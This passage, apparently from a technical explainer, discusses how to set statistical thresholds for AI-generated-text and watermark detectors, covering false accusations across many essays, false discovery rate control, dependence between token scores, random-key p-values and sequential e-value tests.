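A threshold that is acceptable for testing one document may produce too many false accusations when a university tests thousands. If 10,000 students each submit an essay they wrote themselves, a detector with a false positive rate α of 1% falsely accuses about 100 of them. A student who submits 40 such essays during a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false accusation, if the errors are independent. In general, the chance of at least one false positive in m independent tests is 1 − (1 − α)^m.

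| α per essay | Expected false accusations among 10,000 | Words needed in the three-word language at 10% rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2,030 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 3,900 |
| 0.0005% | 0.05 | 5,100 |

The last row limits the chance of any false accusation to about 5%. Reducing α by a factor of 2,000 requires only 2.5 times as much text, because the margin depends on the logarithm of α. The calibration sample must grow far more, because setting a threshold from sorted human scores requires at least 1/α − 1 texts at every length. That is 99 texts for α = 1% and 199,999 for the last row.

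An operator may accept some false accusations if they are a small share of all accusations. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged documents that are false positives. For m documents and a target rate q, the procedure sorts the documents' p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most rq/m, and flags the first r documents.

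Suppose the university has 9,900 human essays and 100 model essays. A detector with α = 1% and 90% power flags 99 human essays and 90 model essays, so more than half of the flagged essays are human. With q = 10%, if 80% of the model essays have very small p-values, the procedure sets the p-value cutoff at about 0.09%. It then flags about 80 model essays and 9 human ones.

*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the procedure to find documents that a model trained on, and proves that it controls the false discovery rate when the calibration scores and the scores of documents the model did not train on are jointly exchangeable. Essays in a genre missing from the calibration sample would violate this condition. *A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering* (2026) tests a different procedure across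 19 domains and reports false discovery rates between 16% and 28% for two trained detectors when the target was 20%.

### Why dependence makes thresholds too low

The square-root margin assumes that token scores are independent. If high scores tend to cluster, the total varies more, and a threshold set with this margin is too low. When neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.3, as in Janga and Zhan's simulations, the standard deviation of a long text's total is about 1.36 times what it would be if the scores were independent. A threshold meant to give a 1% false-positive rate then gives 4.4%.

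The error is worse at strict thresholds. With the same correlation, a nominal rate of 1 in 200,000 becomes about 1 in 1,700. The university in the example would expect about six false accusations among its 10,000 students, although it had planned for a 5% chance of one.

In watermark tests, the dependence comes from repeated phrases. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) tested 100,000 Wikipedia texts with ten keys each in each setting, and found false-positive rates far above the theoretical ones. One entry on a genus of insects, which contained a long run of line breaks, had a p-value of 10⁻²¹ in a test for a green-red watermark, although it had no watermark.

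Part of the discrepancy came from the normal approximation, which Fernandez and colleagues replaced with exact distributions. In human text, the number of green tokens follows a binomial distribution and Aaronson's sum follows a gamma distribution. The difference is small at α = 1%. But at α = one in a million, the threshold for a 400-token text under Aaronson's test is 495 with the normal approximation and 502 with the exact distribution. The lower threshold would produce about 4.5 false positives in a million.

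The rest came from repetition. Scoring each combination of window and token only once made the measured rates agree with theory, except when the key did not depend on the preceding tokens. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) reports the same remedy for a green-red watermark. Without it, the threshold needed for a 0.1% false-positive rate stayed above the theoretical 3.09 standard deviations as texts grew longer.

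Dependence doesn't always raise the false-positive rate. In tests of *TANGO* (2026), a watermark that links pairs of tokens, correlations in ordinary web text lowered the average score by about half a standard deviation. None of 500 unwatermarked texts exceeded the threshold of four standard deviations. This shows, with 95% confidence, only that the false-positive rate is below 0.74%. The sample is too small to confirm the rate of about 1 in 30,000 that a normal distribution implies at that threshold.

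### Comparing the true key with random ones

For watermarks in agents' actions, removing repeats would leave little to score, and overlapping windows share actions anyway. An and colleagues instead measure the chance variation on the log itself. They score the log with the true key and then with M random wrong keys, and compute

p = (1 + number of wrong keys that score at least as high as the true one) / (M + 1).

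The detector flags the log if p is at most α. If the log has no connection with the true key, that key behaves like another random key, and its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the M + 1 scores, so the false-positive rate is at most α at every length. Habits, repeated actions, overlapping windows, deletions and replacements affect all the scores alike. The operator doesn't need to know ε or have a model of how an unwatermarked agent behaves.

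With the 1,000 wrong keys that An and colleagues use, the p-value can't fall below about 0.1%. A threshold of 1 in 200,000 would need 199,999 wrong keys. The method also fails if someone has learned which actions the key makes more likely and forged a log to match, because the log then depends on the key.

The guarantee is an average over keys, but an operator usually keeps one key for many documents. With an unlucky choice of key, the detector could flag a stock phrase every time it appears. *DenMark* (2026), which describes a watermark for models that don't write strictly from left to right, tested for this with 100 random keys at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. The average rate was about 0.6%, and the highest for any key was 0.98%. Its detector used a separate calibration for each 25-token range of lengths.

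### Checking after every token

An operator who wants to stop an agent as soon as the evidence is strong enough cannot validly do so by repeating a fixed-length test after every action. The standardised total of a human record fluctuates, and its highest value so far grows without limit, roughly as √(2 log log n), so it will eventually pass any fixed threshold. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) makes the same point about trying several detectors or several opening portions of one document. A threshold set for one detector at one length does not limit the chance that at least one of these tests gives a false alarm.

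Sequential tests can use the same threshold at every length. They score the text with e-values, which are non-negative and average at most 1 under the null hypothesis that the record is human. The detector multiplies the e-values as tokens arrive and flags the record if the product reaches 1/α, which is 100 when α is 0.01. However long a human record gets, its product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, for the same reason that a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 dollars.

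For unwatermarked records, Saha and Ramdas build the e-value from Huber's clipped likelihood ratio r(x), which lies between c′ and c″:

E(x) = r(x) / (m₀ + (c″ − c′)ε).

Here m₀ is the average of r(x) over unedited human text. An editor who changes the human distribution by a total variation distance of at most ε can raise that average by at most (c″ − c′)ε, so dividing r(x) by m₀ + (c″ − c′)ε keeps the average of E(x) at or below 1. This bound holds at each step whatever came before, so the editor may choose each change after seeing all the earlier words.

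In the three-word language with ε = 1%, each A multiplies the product by 1.171, each B by 0.996 and each C by 0.548. The table shows roughly how many words of model text it takes, on average, for the product to reach 100.

| ε | Unedited model text | Worst edits within ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 115 | 115 |
| 1% | 140 | 180 |
| 2% | 170 | 330 |
| 3% | 220 | 1,000 |
| 4% | 300 | The product tends to shrink |

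These averages are shorter than the 160 words of the fixed-length test, but the number of words needed varies widely between texts. To catch 90% of unedited model texts, the sequential test needs about 200 words with ε = 0 and 240 with ε = 1%. In the slow cases, a test that can stop early therefore needs about a quarter more text than the fixed-length test, and protecting against 1% editing adds another fifth.

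The last row shows a further drawback. Against the worst edits, this e-value stops accumulating evidence when ε reaches about 3.6%, even though the two sets of possible sources don't overlap until 5%. Saha and Ramdas prove that their test loses little when ε is small, and that its growth rate approaches the best possible one as ε goes to zero, but in this language 4% is too large for the loss to be small.

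For watermarks, the e-values need no ε. Su, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, use the fact that a human token's p-value, p = 1 − Y, is uniform under the Gumbel-max watermark. One of their e-values is

1 − w + w × (−ln p),

where the detector chooses the weight w from earlier tokens. Since −ln p averages 1 for human tokens, so does the e-value. With w = 0.2, a token with a score of 0.9 multiplies the product by 1.26, and one with a score of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.94. Edited tokens slow the growth but can't invalidate the test. Once the product has reached 1/α the verdict stands, so heavy editing later in the text can't undo the evidence from an intact opening.

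### Setting a threshold without knowing ε or the human source

An operator who knows neither quantity exactly can still set a threshold. The operator has to set it to allow for uncertainty about human text, and chooses the minimum length to allow for uncertainty about edits to model text.

1. If the record may have a watermark, use its known null distribution. Count repeated windows once, or compare the true key with random ones. Steps 2 and 3 are then unnecessary.
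2. Otherwise, collect human records of the same kind and length, including ones that people have polished in ordinary ways. Calibrate each group of writers separately and use the highest threshold. With too few records for that, use the highest group average as μ₀ in the formula.
3. Choose the clipping limits in advance. Then add nε₀(b − μ₀) for human edits that the sample may not cover, with ε₀ as a credible upper limit.
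4. Set α from the number of records, and use e-values if anyone will check a record before it is complete.
5. Choose the largest amount of rewriting that the detector should withstand, and calculate the length at which power is still acceptable. Give no verdict on shorter records.
6. Test the threshold on new human records, and report the upper confidence limit on the false-positive rate as well as the observed rate.

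Janga and Zhan use a similar rule for step 5, under which a detector abstains at any length where the upper confidence limit on its power is below a chosen floor. With a floor of 50%, only Binoculars at 200 tokens gave verdicts, and with a floor of 80%, no detector did at any length they tested.

Suppose writers' long-run shares of As in the three-word language range from 49% to 52%, and up to 1% of human words may be replacements. The highest human average is then 52.5%. With 1,000 records and a false-positive rate of α = 0.01%, the cutoff at 5,000 words is 55.1%, and the operator expects at most 0.1 false accusations. The detector catches over 99% of model texts with 5% of their words rewritten in the worst way, but only about 6% of those with 10% rewritten. Catching 90% of the texts with 10% rewritten would require about 27,000 words per text, compared with 2,030 when the operator knew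 the human source exactly and accepted a false-positive rate of 1%.
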